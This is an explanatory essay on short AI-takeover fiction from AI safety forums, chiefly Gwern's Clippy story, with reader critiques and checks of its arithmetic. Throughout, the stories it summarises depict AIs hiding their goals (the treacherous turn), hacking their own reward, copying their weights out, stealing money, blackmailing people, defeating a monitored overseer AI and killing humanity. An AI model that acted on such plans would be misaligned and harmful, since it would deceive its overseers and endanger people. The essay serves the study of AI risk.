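# Short fictional AI takeover stories on AI safety forums, 2022 to 2025

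## What a takeover story is and where the form came from

A takeover story is a short piece of fiction that tells step by step how an AI system gains control over humanity. Most are a few thousand words long and set within a few years of when they were written. Between 2022 and 2025, the best-known examples appeared on or near two forums where researchers discuss the dangers of AI: LessWrong, which is about reasoning and AI risk, and the Effective Altruism Forum, whose members try to work out how to do the most good.

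Readers on AI safety forums take the stories as both entertainment and threat analysis. The two are close by LessWrong's own definition, since its reference page *Threat Models (AI)* defines a threat model as a story of how a particular risk plays out. The page credits a fuller version to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, for whom the ideal threat model combines an account of how people come to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine as capable as a person at all tasks) with an account of how that machine causes an existential catastrophe. A takeover story tries to present both accounts in scenes.

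Both sceptics of AI risk and sympathisers ask how software with no body and an off switch would defeat eight billion people. In April 2022, Yitz asked LessWrong readers for detailed descriptions of such a disaster in *List of concrete hypotheticals for AI takeover?* (2022). One answer pointed to a story that Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, had published the month before. In another reply, a reader called even that story "surprisingly abstract" and sketched a program that would order Codex, OpenAI's coding model, to improve its own source code repeatedly. Authors cannot write down a plan cleverer than they can think up, but a story can support a *possibility claim* that at least one route to the outcome exists, however likely or unlikely it may be.

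### The vocabulary

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called its *weights*. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, so copying the file can be the turning point of a plot. *Compute* is the computing power needed to train or run a model. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. A *misaligned* system pursues goals its developers did not intend, whether or not it is hostile to anyone.

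A *hard takeoff* is a rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability within hours, days or weeks, though definitions vary. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* page allows minutes, days or months for a hard takeoff and years or decades for a soft one. The forum post *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scheme, which reserves "fast" for minutes, hours or days and calls a rise that takes months "moderate". Two people who agree that a rise would take six months may therefore disagree about whether to call it hard. A plot depends more on whether anybody has time to notice and respond.

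Bostrom also coined the term *treacherous turn* for the moment when an AI that behaved well while it was weak acts against humans because it can now win. He leads up to the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) with a short story. Driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians, but accidents become rarer as engineers make the systems smarter, and everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a far more capable system in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). It behaves well, and better as it gets smarter, so the researchers let it out. Its behavior in the sandbox was no evidence of good intentions, because a system with bad intentions would have had the same reasons to behave well.

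Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI might accept shutdown if it expected its makers to build a successor with a similar goal, and it might malfunction in a reassuring way so that the engineers would trust the next system more. The turn might also come from a discovery. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy gives good answers and earns money until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal better. It keeps this idea to itself if others could still stop it.

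A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in power large enough that nobody else can stop its holder. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry adds that the notion is relative to circumstances (what would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today) and that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. This distinction is easy to lose in a fast-moving plot. For example, an AI that released a plague and then lost its own electricity supply would have caused great destruction without achieving domination.

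### Four forerunners

Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, wrote *That Alien Message* (2008) in response to people who told him that there is a limit to how much anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. The story puts humanity in the position of the AI. The average human IQ is 140, and the stars begin to flicker, sending about one bit per second. After a month and a half, they have sent 4,194,304 bits, which form a single picture of somewhere else. The next picture comes ten years later. Human scientists work out the physics of another universe from a handful of these pictures. They eventually conclude that their own world is a simulation and that the beings sending the pictures from outside it are not very bright.

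Then humanity breaks out. It plays dumb, talks the aliens into giving it internet access and hacks into their servers. With stolen money, it pays an unsuspecting alien to mix the contents of some vials that arrive by post. The vials contain the local equivalent of proteins, which assemble themselves into tiny machines that build better ones. The time from first conversation to escape is three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, who run about sixty billion times faster.

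Yudkowsky grants that deduction has a limit, since one more bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, but he denies that human scientists come anywhere near it. The story illustrates this, but it also gives its captives enormous speed, perfect unity and endless patience, which a real AI might not have. Later writers could take from it a complete sequence of steps, from persuasion through hacking and money to biology by mail, and a captive that hides how clever it is. Rational Animations adapted it into a film, *That Alien Message* (2024), sixteen years later.

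*Friendship is Optimal* (2012), a piece of *My Little Pony* fan fiction by a writer with the pen name Iceman, is a stranger ancestor. According to its TV Tropes page, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game, and the studio's chief executive, a leading AI expert, builds an artificial Princess Celestia to run it. She gives this "Celest-A.I." the goal of satisfying everybody's values through friendship and ponies, always with their consent. The consent requirement offers little protection, because the machine understands human psychology so well, and gains so much influence over events, that it can get almost anyone to agree to be uploaded, which means leaving the body for a digital life in the game.

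In a LessWrong post, Iceman thanked the forum's readers for editing the story and announced that it would be published in instalments on a fan-fiction site. Gwern reports in *MLP*, a long review of the cartoon and its fans, that readers split fairly evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a particularly horrifying dystopia. Iceman's contribution to the form was a takeover without a battle, in which the AI does what its maker asked, but the request was slightly wrong. In *Noosphere89's Shortform*, Noosphere89 blames this and other fan fiction for some of the forum's belief in AI doom.

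By 2021 the writers were AI researchers and the settings had become recognisable. In April 2021 Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. It has no villain and hardly any characters. Machine-learning systems take over factories, investment, weapons design and the design of further machine-learning systems. People, who can no longer follow the details, judge all of it by results. Some of the early results are fake. A financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report a strong quarter with no revenue behind it. People respond sensibly, with penalties, more cameras and new auditors to check the existing ones.

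Each repair teaches the systems to ensure that no trouble appears in reports. For years the surest way to do that is to cause no trouble, but eventually it is to control the reports. Machines disable the sensors, seize the data centres and send themselves good reports forever, and they stop or kill anyone who would interfere. The word "outer" in the title refers to this kind of failure, in which the systems faithfully pursue the goal that people trained into them, but the goal itself was wrong.

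Christiano assumed in this story that alignment was harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected. He put it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count, so it was not his central forecast. He presented it as the latest in a series of gradually improving attempts, credited a wider community that had been refining failure stories together, and ended with a list of ways to change the plot. In one variant, the AI has some arbitrary goal and behaves well in training only to gain power later, which Christiano thought would usually make failure come somewhat earlier.

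Edouard Harris's *AI takeoff story* (2021) contributed a premise to the form. It is set in a universe where the scaling hypothesis, the idea that an AI gets smarter simply by getting bigger, is completely right. Every network design has a ceiling on its ability, and how close a network gets to it depends on the size and variety of its training data and on the compute used in training. A network might become smart from a quadrillion words of text, but not from a quadrillion games of tic-tac-toe. The first laboratories to understand this gain an edge, so they stop refining their designs and put their effort into simple models, huge datasets and hard problems. On this premise, AI can become dangerous without anyone having a brilliant idea. Gwern built on the same premise a year later.

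### Sudden seizure and gradual loss

In Yudkowsky's story the captives win in three days, while in Christiano's the humans lose over several years. Christiano centred his story on a transition of about three years and guessed that the real one would take between three and thirty. In *Tales Of Takeover In CCF-World*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander links the two scenarios to rival schools of thought. Yudkowsky's school expects a superintelligent AI to take over quickly. The school around the funder Open Philanthropy expects people to hand large parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants of nearly human ability, in a takeoff that is fast but has no sudden jump.

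Christiano's story and sudden takeover stories both end in a violent seizure of power, but they differ in when humans lose the ability to prevent it. In a sudden takeover, humans keep that ability until shortly before the end, and better security at the laboratory might have saved everyone. In Christiano's story, people can see for a long time that they are on a dangerous course they can't safely leave. They could still shut the machinery down, but any country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and by the time the machines strike, humans can do little to resist. A treaty would have helped because countries could have acted together, whereas a stronger sandbox would not have addressed the problem.

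Sudden seizure makes the easier plot, with one machine, one plan and little time, and some researchers still defend the idea. *Foom & Doom 1*, a later LessWrong essay, predicts that some future kind of AI, unlike today's language models, will go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with 0 to 30 person-years of research. The rise would be extremely sharp and happen in one place.

### Stories, forecasts and essays

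The researchers who wrote these pieces also argued about method. In June 2021 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, held an online workshop for writing "vignettes", or short future histories. According to *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, participants were to write a vignette, let others criticize its implausible parts, such as the US government failing to act, then revise it and repeat the process. The vignettes did not need literary merit. One purpose, according to AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), was to check that abstract views about AI, including theories of extinction, had at least one plausible concrete instance.

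Daniel Kokotajlo, who organised the workshop with Katja Grace, complained in *What 2026 looks like* (2021) that "most stories are written backwards", with the author starting from an ending and arranging events to reach it. He instead wrote a history of 2022, took it as given when writing 2023, and continued this way to 2026, choosing at each step the most plausible detailed continuation he could find. Long scenario forecasts such as *AI 2027* (2025), which Kokotajlo wrote with Alexander and others, differ from takeover stories in that their writers commit to dates and speeds and, as they told the Dwarkesh Podcast, want to be right as well as to make the ending feel earned.

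Writers of takeover stories usually start with the AI's victory and work backwards to find a way it could happen. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024), a survey of methods for exploring the future of AI, Shahar Avin lists the need to entertain as a standing weakness of fiction about it, but notes that fiction has long dominated thinking on the subject. An essay, by contrast, argues for its claims in the author's own voice, though it may contain a story, as Bostrom's chapter does. The distinction is not always clear. The blog Cold Takes published a piece full of AI catastrophes with a notice that it was more for visualising possibilities than for providing arguments, and referred readers to other parts of the series for those.

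LessWrong's *AI Risk Concrete Stories* page lists nearly fifty posts, many of which are not stories. They include a six-part survey of catastrophic risks and a link to a newspaper report about a British prime minister. A takeover story in the strict sense is short, is narrative throughout, belongs to the forums or has close ties to them, and ends in a takeover or on the brink of one. *Friendship is Optimal* and *AI 2027* are too long to qualify. The two posts on the page with the highest scores from reader votes both qualify. They are Joshua Clymer's "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years" (February 2025; 426 points, 142 comments) and Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022; 419 points, 120 comments).

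## The Clippy story of 2022

Gwern's story is the older of those two by almost three years. It began as a reply in another LessWrong thread, and Gwern published it as a separate post on 9 March 2022. Most of the text later moved to Gwern's website. In the introduction, Gwern asks readers to imagine a hard takeoff "using only known sorts of NN & scaling effects". NN stands for neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, which get their abilities from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Scaling effects are the gains from greater size, data and compute, the premise of Harris's story a year earlier. Gwern also wanted to "defamiliarize" the machine learning of 2022, making research that insiders took for granted look strange again, so the text includes many links to papers and reports of real events.

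*Clippy²*, a reader's post about the story, credits it with assuming only software and supercomputing power that already exist. That is too generous, because the story takes place in "20XX", when companies own tenth-generation AI chips and have networks that keep learning indefinitely without forgetting what they learned before. The claim about known effects holds better for the kinds of events in the plot, such as a sudden jump in a network's ability, than for the size of those events.

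### One night at MoogleBook

The headings mark the passage of time, from "1 Second" to "1 Century". Under "1 Second", a researcher at MoogleBook, whose name blends Google's and Facebook's, restarts an experiment because an anonymous reviewer of a paper wants error bars, which show how much a result varies between runs. The experiment is an automated search for machine-learning programs. It randomly combines elementary chip operations, such as matrix multiplication, and tests the resulting programs on a large family of simulated games. Programs that collect more *reward* (the score that the training software gives for success) survive and produce variants.

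Gwern grants that this kind of evolution is about as crude as a search can be and still work. But it needs to find very little information, because a complete description of a good image-recognition network takes only about 1,000 bits. Over many generations, the search rediscovers neural networks and the standard way of training them, and produces programs that learn how to learn. Gwern uses the name HQU for both the search and the programs it produces, which later caused some confusion among careful readers.

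The researcher doesn't report the run because no rule requires it. After an earlier disaster, the FluttershAI incident (another *My Little Pony* joke), an agreement called the Taipei Entente required developers to report any run above 50,000 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is the work done in a day by a machine performing a million billion calculations per second. FluttershAI had used more than 75,000 petaflop-days, and HQU stays under the limit. A bigger run would also need a month's notice and an ethics board's approval, and the researcher would miss the deadline for answering the reviewer. The rule has a loophole because it counts only the compute in a single run and ignores the compute used for the datasets and earlier models that the run depends on. The researcher knows this and regards it as quibbling.

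Under "1 Minute" the researcher leaves for the bars of San Francisco, expecting results by the following afternoon. Under "1 Hour" HQU learns, across thousands of tasks, that the general way to solve a problem is to seize control of the environment. It also gets lucky, though Gwern doesn't say exactly how. The search may have added one line that rescaled some numbers, fixed a fault in how the program stored memories, or found a design that people had tried thirty years earlier and dropped too soon. Or a defective processor may have given the program more resources than it should have had. The idea behind this list is that a network with a serious bug often works fairly well, so nobody can tell how much one repair would improve it.

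In "1 Day", HQU suddenly *groks* a set of tasks at three in the morning, when nobody is watching the logs. After long memorising the examples, it grasps the general rule. Anyone looking at the graphs would have seen a small bump. HQU now has the concept of an agent inside a world and applies it to itself. Researchers had expected this only in models at least a hundred times larger than the largest in existence, and HQU is small. The reviewer's demand for error bars had led to unusually large training batches, which steadied the run from the start. The researcher had not read a preprint from MoogleBook's own European division, which reported that such leaps could happen in smaller models than people thought.

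### Why a 0.001% chance is enough

HQU is trained partly by predicting text, including an old web page about AIs that seem safe at first, then make a treacherous turn and pursue some arbitrary goal, such as manufacturing paperclips. The page is written as a dialogue with an evil AI named Clippy. The name refers both to a standard thought experiment about a machine that turns the world into paperclips and to the paperclip-shaped assistant in Microsoft Office, which used to interrupt people with remarks like the story's title. MoogleBook had censored its training data for a list of politically sensitive terms, but the list did not include "paperclip".

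To predict Clippy's next words, HQU has to model Clippy's circumstances, which resemble its own. Like HQU, Clippy would have been trained on a huge variety of tasks, with a few improvised safety measures added. The hypothesis "I am Clippy" makes HQU's predictions slightly better. The text is fiction, but people often write fiction about real things, and HQU gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.001%.

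A later text about a game involving paperclips leads HQU to imagine the rest of the plan. Clippy seizes the computers that hold its reward score, sets the score as high as it likes and takes over the world so that nobody can ever interrupt it. HQU runs this future through its reward estimator, the part of the network that predicts how much reward a course of action will bring, and gets a higher value than any it has met before. HQU understands that its makers did not intend this and would call it cheating, but it does not care what they intended.

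The arithmetic is the same as in Pascal's wager, where a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any ordinary consideration. Suppose p is the probability that Clippy's plan will work for HQU, R is the reward if it does, and r is the ordinary reward that HQU gives up by trying. The plan is worth trying when p × R is greater than r. If p is 0.001%, or one in 100,000, the takeover has to yield more than 100,000 times as much reward as the assigned work. A machine that can write its own score for as long as its computers last would easily exceed that. Even if p were one in a billion, the plan could still be worth trying, because R has no obvious limit.

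Gwern then adds a feedback loop. HQU begins to favor actions that Clippy would take, such as learning how to break into computers, and it treats this behavior as evidence that it is Clippy, since Clippy is more likely than anything else to behave this way. The probability reaches 0.1% and keeps rising by one unit of log odds an hour. If these are natural logarithms, the odds multiply by about 2.7 every hour, and HQU would need about seven more hours to reach an even chance. Its shortcut is to break into another computer. Because only Clippy would do this, and not a safe AI, one break-in will make HQU practically certain that it is Clippy.

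Several readers found the motive harder to believe than the hacking. One pointed out, under Gwern's forum post, that training strengthens whatever actions brought reward in the past. A system trained this way need not become a planner that adds up future reward, and HQU had never been rewarded for conquest. The story gets around this objection because it stipulates that HQU has a built-in estimator that assigns a value to any future it can imagine. Another reader, mlogan, asked why HQU did not find old posts about well-behaved AIs and conclude that it might be one of those. HQU would also lose less by trying good behavior first, because the rewards of conquest would still be there later if it turned out to be Clippy. Algon, who defended the story's account of the motive, conceded that HQU might reason like that, but thought betrayal more likely, and increasingly so the weaker MoogleBook's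 safety methods were.

A reader named jbash raised another objection. Computers can store infinity as a number, so a machine that can write infinity into its own score has nothing left to gain from the world and no reason to defend the score afterwards. Charlie Steiner suggested that HQU might predict its future reward in a number format that has no infinity, but jbash replied that the usual format for decimal numbers has one. These objections leave the motive possible but make it look like one of many paths a newly self-aware HQU could take, though Gwern's story needs only one run to take it. Another reader, worried that future models would find the page, asked whether Gwern could keep web crawlers off it.

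### From one copy to a billion devices

HQU has no direct way out of MoogleBook, but its training includes the live internet because the company wants agents that can cope with any website. HQU finds a badly written site, exploits a common flaw and copies its weights to the site's server. When a model copies its own weights to computers its developer does not control, this is usually called *self-exfiltration*. The 50-terabyte transfer does not set off MoogleBook's alarms because the company moves far larger amounts all the time. From this point Gwern calls the system Clippy. It cannot tell whether anyone has noticed its escape, so it decides to move fast.

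"1 Week" runs from one Friday to the next. On the first Friday, Clippy finds an arithmetic error in a new cryptocurrency worth a few billion dollars and uses it to create coins that nobody can detect. When traders work out what happened on Saturday, Clippy has already exchanged its coins for other currencies and is renting every AI chip it can find. Cloud companies check customers' identities and limit how much a new account can rent, but Clippy gets past these controls with stolen credentials, hired people and invented faces on video calls.

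On Sunday Clippy is spending $50 million an hour out of a few hundred million, which will last less than a day, so it needs free hardware. The rented machines are too slowly connected to train a new model well, but they are good at search, in which many copies of the existing model explore different possibilities at the same time. Gwern estimates that ten times the compute adds about 200 points to a searching program's Elo rating, the measure of strength used in chess. A player with a 200-point advantage wins about three games in four. Clippy has more than a hundred times its original compute, which by the same rule gives it a 400-point advantage and a win rate of about 91%.

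Clippy chooses the game of finding a *zero-day*, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. It finds one in Linux, the operating system on a huge number of phones, appliances and servers, and installs itself on about a billion machines powerful enough to be useful. Gwern calls the networked copies "Clippæ". Together they have more than 10,000 times the compute Clippy began with. Very small, specialised copies run on single devices such as phones. The copies that direct them are also compressed, to about 1% of the original size, and lose about 1% of the original's ability.

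The attack on people begins on Monday. Copies post forged remarks in the names of security and AI researchers, who lose their jobs or are at least ignored. Other copies feed each heavy internet user a personalized ideology and blackmail those who are slow to adopt it. For presidents and similarly important people, the network trains an imitation of each person on everything they have published, then tests approaches on it until one works. The MoogleBook researcher has spent the weekend losing money on the cryptocurrency and celebrating an accepted paper, and spends Monday arguing on Twitter.

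### The safe system that was too slow

Humanity has a stronger machine, LevAIthan, which is in a national laboratory and is about a hundred times the size of HQU. Its builders took safety seriously and used *factored cognition*, which splits a large problem among many small models, each less capable than a person. The models pass messages in English or program code so that people can read everything. To stop them from developing a secret code, the builders keep randomly replacing some of them with older, frozen models or with people, who would not understand hidden messages and so would not pass them on.

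This makes LevAIthan slow. Gwern cites Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. In LevAIthan, that part is the humans. Odd movements in markets and on social media trigger the system on Monday, and it takes most of the day to reach a conclusion. It then tells its overseers, in effect, to push the big red button now. The managers who read this don't have the authority to do so, but they are allowed to check for a false alarm, so they start a second run and an audit of the first.

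While they do so, Clippæ take over commercial and military drones and send them to the laboratory, along with bomb threats and lawsuits. The laboratory's safety devices respond to the fire and power failure by blowing up its connections, and LevAIthan never runs again.

The episode is the closest the story comes to an argument about policy. The alignment work succeeds, in that LevAIthan is honest and its warning is correct, but every safeguard that makes it trustworthy also makes it slow, and its opponent has no safeguards. The slowness matters because Gwern made the takeover so fast. If it had lasted a year, a day's delay and a second opinion would have done little harm.

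### Clippy2 and the end of humanity

On Tuesday the network breaks into a secret, one-of-a-kind supercomputer and makes it its headquarters, while most of the other machines train a new and much larger model from scratch. On Wednesday a few people take apart the software on an infected device and work out what it is. On Thursday the better-organised parts of the internet shut down under old plans, and the new model, Clippy2, is ready the same day.

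The shutdown helps Clippy2. Large companies obey the law and shut down, causing a worldwide recession, but thousands of smaller networks stay up, and some governments treat the quarantine as an act of war. A reader called PoignardAzur commented on the forum post that this was far too pessimistic, since people could switch off the main exchange points and data centres within minutes. Gwern replied that Russia had prepared for about a decade to cut off its own internet, with only partial success, and that closing power stations would not turn off satellite links. PoignardAzur answered that Russia was not trying nearly as hard as a government would in an apocalypse, and did not control the Ukrainian cities where the data centres were. The war in Ukraine was only a few weeks old at the time, and was little evidence of what a united and terrified world could do.

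Clippy2 matches the best human minds at nearly everything and surpasses them at most things. It then kills everyone, but the story gives few details of how. It includes a paragraph on tiny machines that spread and devour, and a long list of things people are not supposed to do, several of which concern nuclear weapons. When a reader objected that Gwern had left out the factories such machines would need, Gwern complained that people kept missing the nuclear war and the plagues made from synthetic DNA. Missing them is understandable, because readers have to infer the nuclear war from the list, and the plagues are even harder to find.

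In the middle of the killing, the narrator assures readers that Clippy2 does not really think. According to the narrator, it has no consciousness or true understanding, and its plans and actions are fake. The passage ends, "(The deaths, however, are real.)" One reader could not tell whether this was mockery or Gwern's sincere opinion. Gwern confirmed that it was mockery, aimed at people who dismiss neural networks as "just" one thing or another. Gwern argued that if a system can fold proteins and fly fleets of drones without consciousness, its lack of consciousness does not make people any safer, and would drop the word "consciousness" from discussions of AI safety.

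Under "1 Month", the network has the Earth to itself and begins to worry about aliens. It thinks the universe is probably empty but can't be completely sure, and the reward at stake is enormous, so it launches the remaining long-range missiles. The reasoning is the same as on the first night, with aliens in place of Clippy. The headings "1 Year", "1 Decade" and "1 Century" have no text under them.

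### The compute sum

When the story reaches its second Friday, Gwern adds up the compute. HQU ran for one day on 4,096 chips, each equivalent to at least 8 ordinary devices. Clippæ could spare half of their billion devices for research, and Gwern counts seven days of that use.

- HQU: 4,096 × 8 × 1 day = 32,768 device-days
- Clippæ: 500,000,000 × 7 days = 3,500,000,000 device-days

The second figure is about 107,000 times the first, close to Gwern's "100,000× or so". Seven days is slightly too long, because the network reached its full size only on Sunday. Using five days gives about 76,000 times, which is still roughly in line with that estimate.

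Gwern then claims that Clippæ have now done 90% of all the computing ever used for the largest AI runs, and humanity 10%. This does not follow. HQU was about a hundredth the size of LevAIthan, so the network's week of computing equals roughly 1,000 LevAIthans. Gwern assumes that the largest runs double in size every 18 months. If LevAIthan counts as 1, its predecessor was 1/2, the one before that 1/4, and so on, so humanity's total is 2. Clippæ's total is 1,000, which is 99.8% of the computing. Gwern's general formula gives nearly the same answer. When something grows k-fold in each period, the latest period accounts for (k − 1)/k of the total, which is 99.9% for a k of 1,000. The formula gives 90% only when k is 10.

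The claim is therefore too modest by the story's own figures, but it would fit those figures under either of two assumptions. People might have made about 56 record-size runs every 18 months instead of one. Or a MoogleBook chip might be worth about 475 ordinary devices instead of 8, which is not absurd if many of the devices are phones. But in that case the network's whole week amounts to only 18 LevAIthans instead of 1,000.

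A larger doubt is whether a device-day is worth as much when the devices are in different houses. An anonymous commenter on Gwern's post, who had written software for supercomputers, thought it absurd that the escaped program could come within a factor of 100,000 of its original speed on scattered machines. That factor is almost exactly the advantage the sum arrives at, so a loss that large would leave Clippæ about where HQU started. Whether the loss applies depends on the job. Copies that search independently hardly need to communicate, and the story uses the rented machines this way. But training one huge model requires all the machines to keep exchanging updates, and in the story each exchange takes several hours.

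Gwern writes that even the largest botnet would take an extremely long time to train a model of Clippy2's size by the usual methods, and that people would shut it down first. In the middle of the week, Clippæ get around this by using a billion devices for research and discovering a better way to train networks, which packs decades of training into days. Two decades in two days would be a speed-up of more than 3,000 times. Nobody had such a method in 2022, so the plot depends on a breakthrough, and this is where the story departs furthest from its stated aim of using only known effects.

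Some of the other numbers are decorative. Clippy2 is a thousand times larger than Clippy and, according to Gwern, "7× smarter", because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 7. Using base 10 would make it three times smarter, and there is no reason in the story to prefer either base.

### The quarrel over the links

LessWrong's readers mostly loved the story. Ruby, who chose it for the site's curated list, hoped that all stories even vaguely like it would remain fiction. One admirer felt "mild existential terror" at the number of links and was impressed that they led to clear examples every time. Jiro replied under Gwern's post that a less charitable description of the links was a "Gish Gallop". The term comes from debates with creationists and means making more weak arguments than an opponent has time to answer.

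Rob Bensinger objected strongly, because the phrase accuses a writer of intending to deceive, and Jiro had offered no evidence of that. Another commenter observed that a gallop consists of many separate arguments for one conclusion, whereas the story offers a single chain of events with a source for each link. Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, asked Jiro which sources failed to support the text. Habryka thought people should be free to raise Jiro's idea and had called it "plausible", but put the chance that it was right at about 1%. Commenters then spent much of the thread debating whether "plausible" means more or less likely than "possible".

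Bensinger also wrote out the criticism he thought Jiro should have made. Jiro would have explained what was wrong with each of the first three references and concluded that the story's realism was "a dishonest magic trick" if the details did not survive inspection. Two commenters did something close to this.

After several attempts at the opening sections, nostalgebraist still could not work out how HQU was put together, despite already knowing most of the ideas in the story and having read many of the papers. The story describes a search that produces programs, and programs that themselves learn, but it was unclear how many such layers there were, what the programs took as input, and which layer held the model of the world. If a program built its picture of the world during one run and lost it at the end, every run would have to start from nothing, and evolutionary search needs an enormous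 number of runs. If the computers of 20XX could handle that many runs of something as clever as HQU, somebody's simpler system should already have taken over the world. The reference to grokking also seemed unnecessary, since any other sudden gain in ability would have served the plot as well.

The version on Gwern's website addresses one of these questions by having each run pass its final weights to the next. The others remain, and they are more damaging than Jiro's complaint. nostalgebraist was willing to treat the references as "load-bearing pieces in a structure" but could not find the structure. Papers can show that evolution finds learning rules, that networks make sudden leaps and that language models imitate characters, without showing that anyone could build one machine in which all of this happens in a single night.

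LGS checked a single citation, the one for Gwern's line that HQU learned "implicit tree search à la MuZero". MuZero is a DeepMind program that plays Go and other games, and tree search means looking ahead through possible moves and replies. LGS pointed out that MuZero's designers wrote the search into the program by hand, so it was not an example of a network that had learned to search inside its own calculations. nostalgebraist, though critical of the story, defended it on this point because MuZero's network learns during training to predict what the hand-written search would recommend, and a network might do that by learning to do some searching itself.

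LGS answered that this showed at most an attempt, and that settling the matter would take a MuZero network that could beat humans at Go with the hand-written search switched off. LGS knew of no paper that reported one. LGS has the better case on the citation, because the paper only leaves open a possibility that the sentence citing it treats as an achievement. This matters little to the story, because implicit search is one of HQU's many skills, and Clippy plans its campaign using ordinary tree search on rented machines.

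The anonymous commenter with the supercomputer experience, who was also a cryptography researcher, objected to the story's account of the cryptocurrency theft. The coin relies on *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone prove that a statement is true, for example that a payment is valid, without revealing anything else. Clippy exploits an error in floating-point arithmetic, the approximate decimal arithmetic of ordinary computing. The researcher, who worked with zero-knowledge proofs every day, replied under Gwern's post that real ones use whole numbers. A typical proof takes about a second to produce and fills tens of kilobytes. Nobody uses floating-point numbers for these proofs, because each one might then take minutes or hours to produce and fill megabytes.

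Gwern answered that cryptocurrency developers often do things nobody should do. One real currency had used ternary arithmetic, which has three digits instead of two, and expensive blunders made the news every week. Designers might even prefer inefficient code, because strange, slow code is a good place to hide a back door, and in the story the coin's designers turn out to have hidden one. The researcher made a convincing case that this particular flaw is very unlikely, but the plot would work with any way to steal a few hundred million dollars.

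The researcher granted that the coin had no bearing on whether a hard takeoff could happen, but used it to test Gwern's reliability. Outsiders cannot judge the passages on neural networks, so if they find mistakes in a field they know, they will trust the rest less. This is a sensible rule for a reader in a hurry, although it only helps them decide how far to trust Gwern and doesn't show whether a given step would work. nostalgebraist, who did know about neural networks, also had trouble with those passages.

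Gwern wanted readers to think on a first reading that the story was all invented jargon and that nothing like it could exist, then to see on a second reading, with the sources visible, how much of it was real. Gwern considered printing the story twice, first without links to its sources and then with them. Ben Pace guessed that ten people would skim for every one who read both versions, but he came to like the idea. After discussing designs with Said Achmiz, who works on the website's code, Gwern settled on a "reader mode". *March 2022 News* (2022), Gwern's newsletter, announced it together with the story. The page opens as plain text, and links show when the reader moves the pointer over them. At the end of the story all the links appear, so anyone who scrolls back up can see the sources for the jargon.

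The device is good at surprising readers. It is less helpful for checking whether the paper on MuZero supports the sentence about MuZero, because the reader still has to open the paper. Gwern admitted to probably overestimating how many readers would go back and check even the occasional link. At least one reader did: Kayden, who came to the story from another website, told Gwern that they had used reader mode exactly as intended, and Gwern replied with "tears of joy".

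## The stories of 2023: agents, assistants and escapes

The dangerous program in Gwern's story is an experiment that nobody outside MoogleBook has heard of before it escapes. Real AI soon became much better known. OpenAI put ChatGPT on the web in November 2022 and released GPT-4, a far more capable model, in March 2023. Within weeks, programmers were sharing AutoGPT and BabyAGI, free programs that turned such a model into an agent by having it write a list of tasks, work through them and feed the results back into its next prompt. Writers of takeover stories could now start from software that their readers used at work. Most of their villains in 2023 are commercial products or open-source programs, whose code anyone may copy and change.

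### A villain that answers questions

The change had begun a little before ChatGPT. In January 2022 OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that was better at following instructions. GPT-3 had learned only to continue text. The OpenAI researcher Jan Leike told Fortune (2022) that if someone asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might reply with similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang. To fix this, OpenAI had people rate the model's answers and trained it to give answers they would rate highly. OpenAI later used this method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* or RLHF, to train ChatGPT.

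Four months after that announcement, Peter Barnett posted "A Story of AI Risk: InstructGPT-N", which is on LessWrong's list of concrete stories and has 24 points and no comments. It is barely a story, since it ends before anyone loses control of anything. A future InstructGPT advises a baker on replacing the eggs in a vegan cake and explains Newton's second law to a student, and people reward it for good answers. Barnett asks what kind of program this training would produce. It might produce one that looks for the answer its trainers would score highest, or one that has some goal of its own and gives good answers so that nobody modifies it before training is over. Both would recommend the same egg substitute, so the trainers couldn't use the scores to tell which one they had.

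The goal could come from something trivial. If a rater likes flowers and rewards answers that lead to more of them in the world, the model may come to value flowers for their own sake. Barnett conceded that training is less likely to find a deceptive program than an honest one, because the deceptive program is more complicated and must keep track of its own goal as well as work out what people want. But there are many more wrong goals than right ones, and Barnett leaned towards expecting a misaligned model. The post was a "minimum example" and not the route to disaster that Barnett thought most likely. It didn't explain how an ordinary chatbot could act on the motive it had acquired.

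### A model that has to make money

*AI Takeover Scenario with Scaled LLMs* appeared on LessWrong on 16 April 2023 under the username simeon_c. The writer had drafted most of it about four months earlier, when ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model (LLM), was new. The writer wanted to start from a few technical assumptions and see what kind of takeover a roughly human-level AI could manage.

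An American company called Magma trains a very large language model on text, then on human feedback, web browsing and programming. It also trains the model to find its own weaknesses so that it can help with audits. This makes the model an expert hacker with exact knowledge of how it is monitored. Magma then teaches it to make money, first in a simulated economy and later, with hardly anyone watching, through a real company, AI Test LLC, whose profit is the model's reward.

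Each training episode lasts about an hour. This matters to the plot because few honest businesses earn anything in their first hour, but a theft can. Dealing with people is slow, and some of them want to meet in person before they trust a supplier. After a few weeks of this, the model tries hacking a small Nigerian bank, and its profit jumps. Training strengthens whatever caused the jump. The model robs several more small banks in poorer countries, earns still more, and concludes that theft on a very large scale would earn the most.

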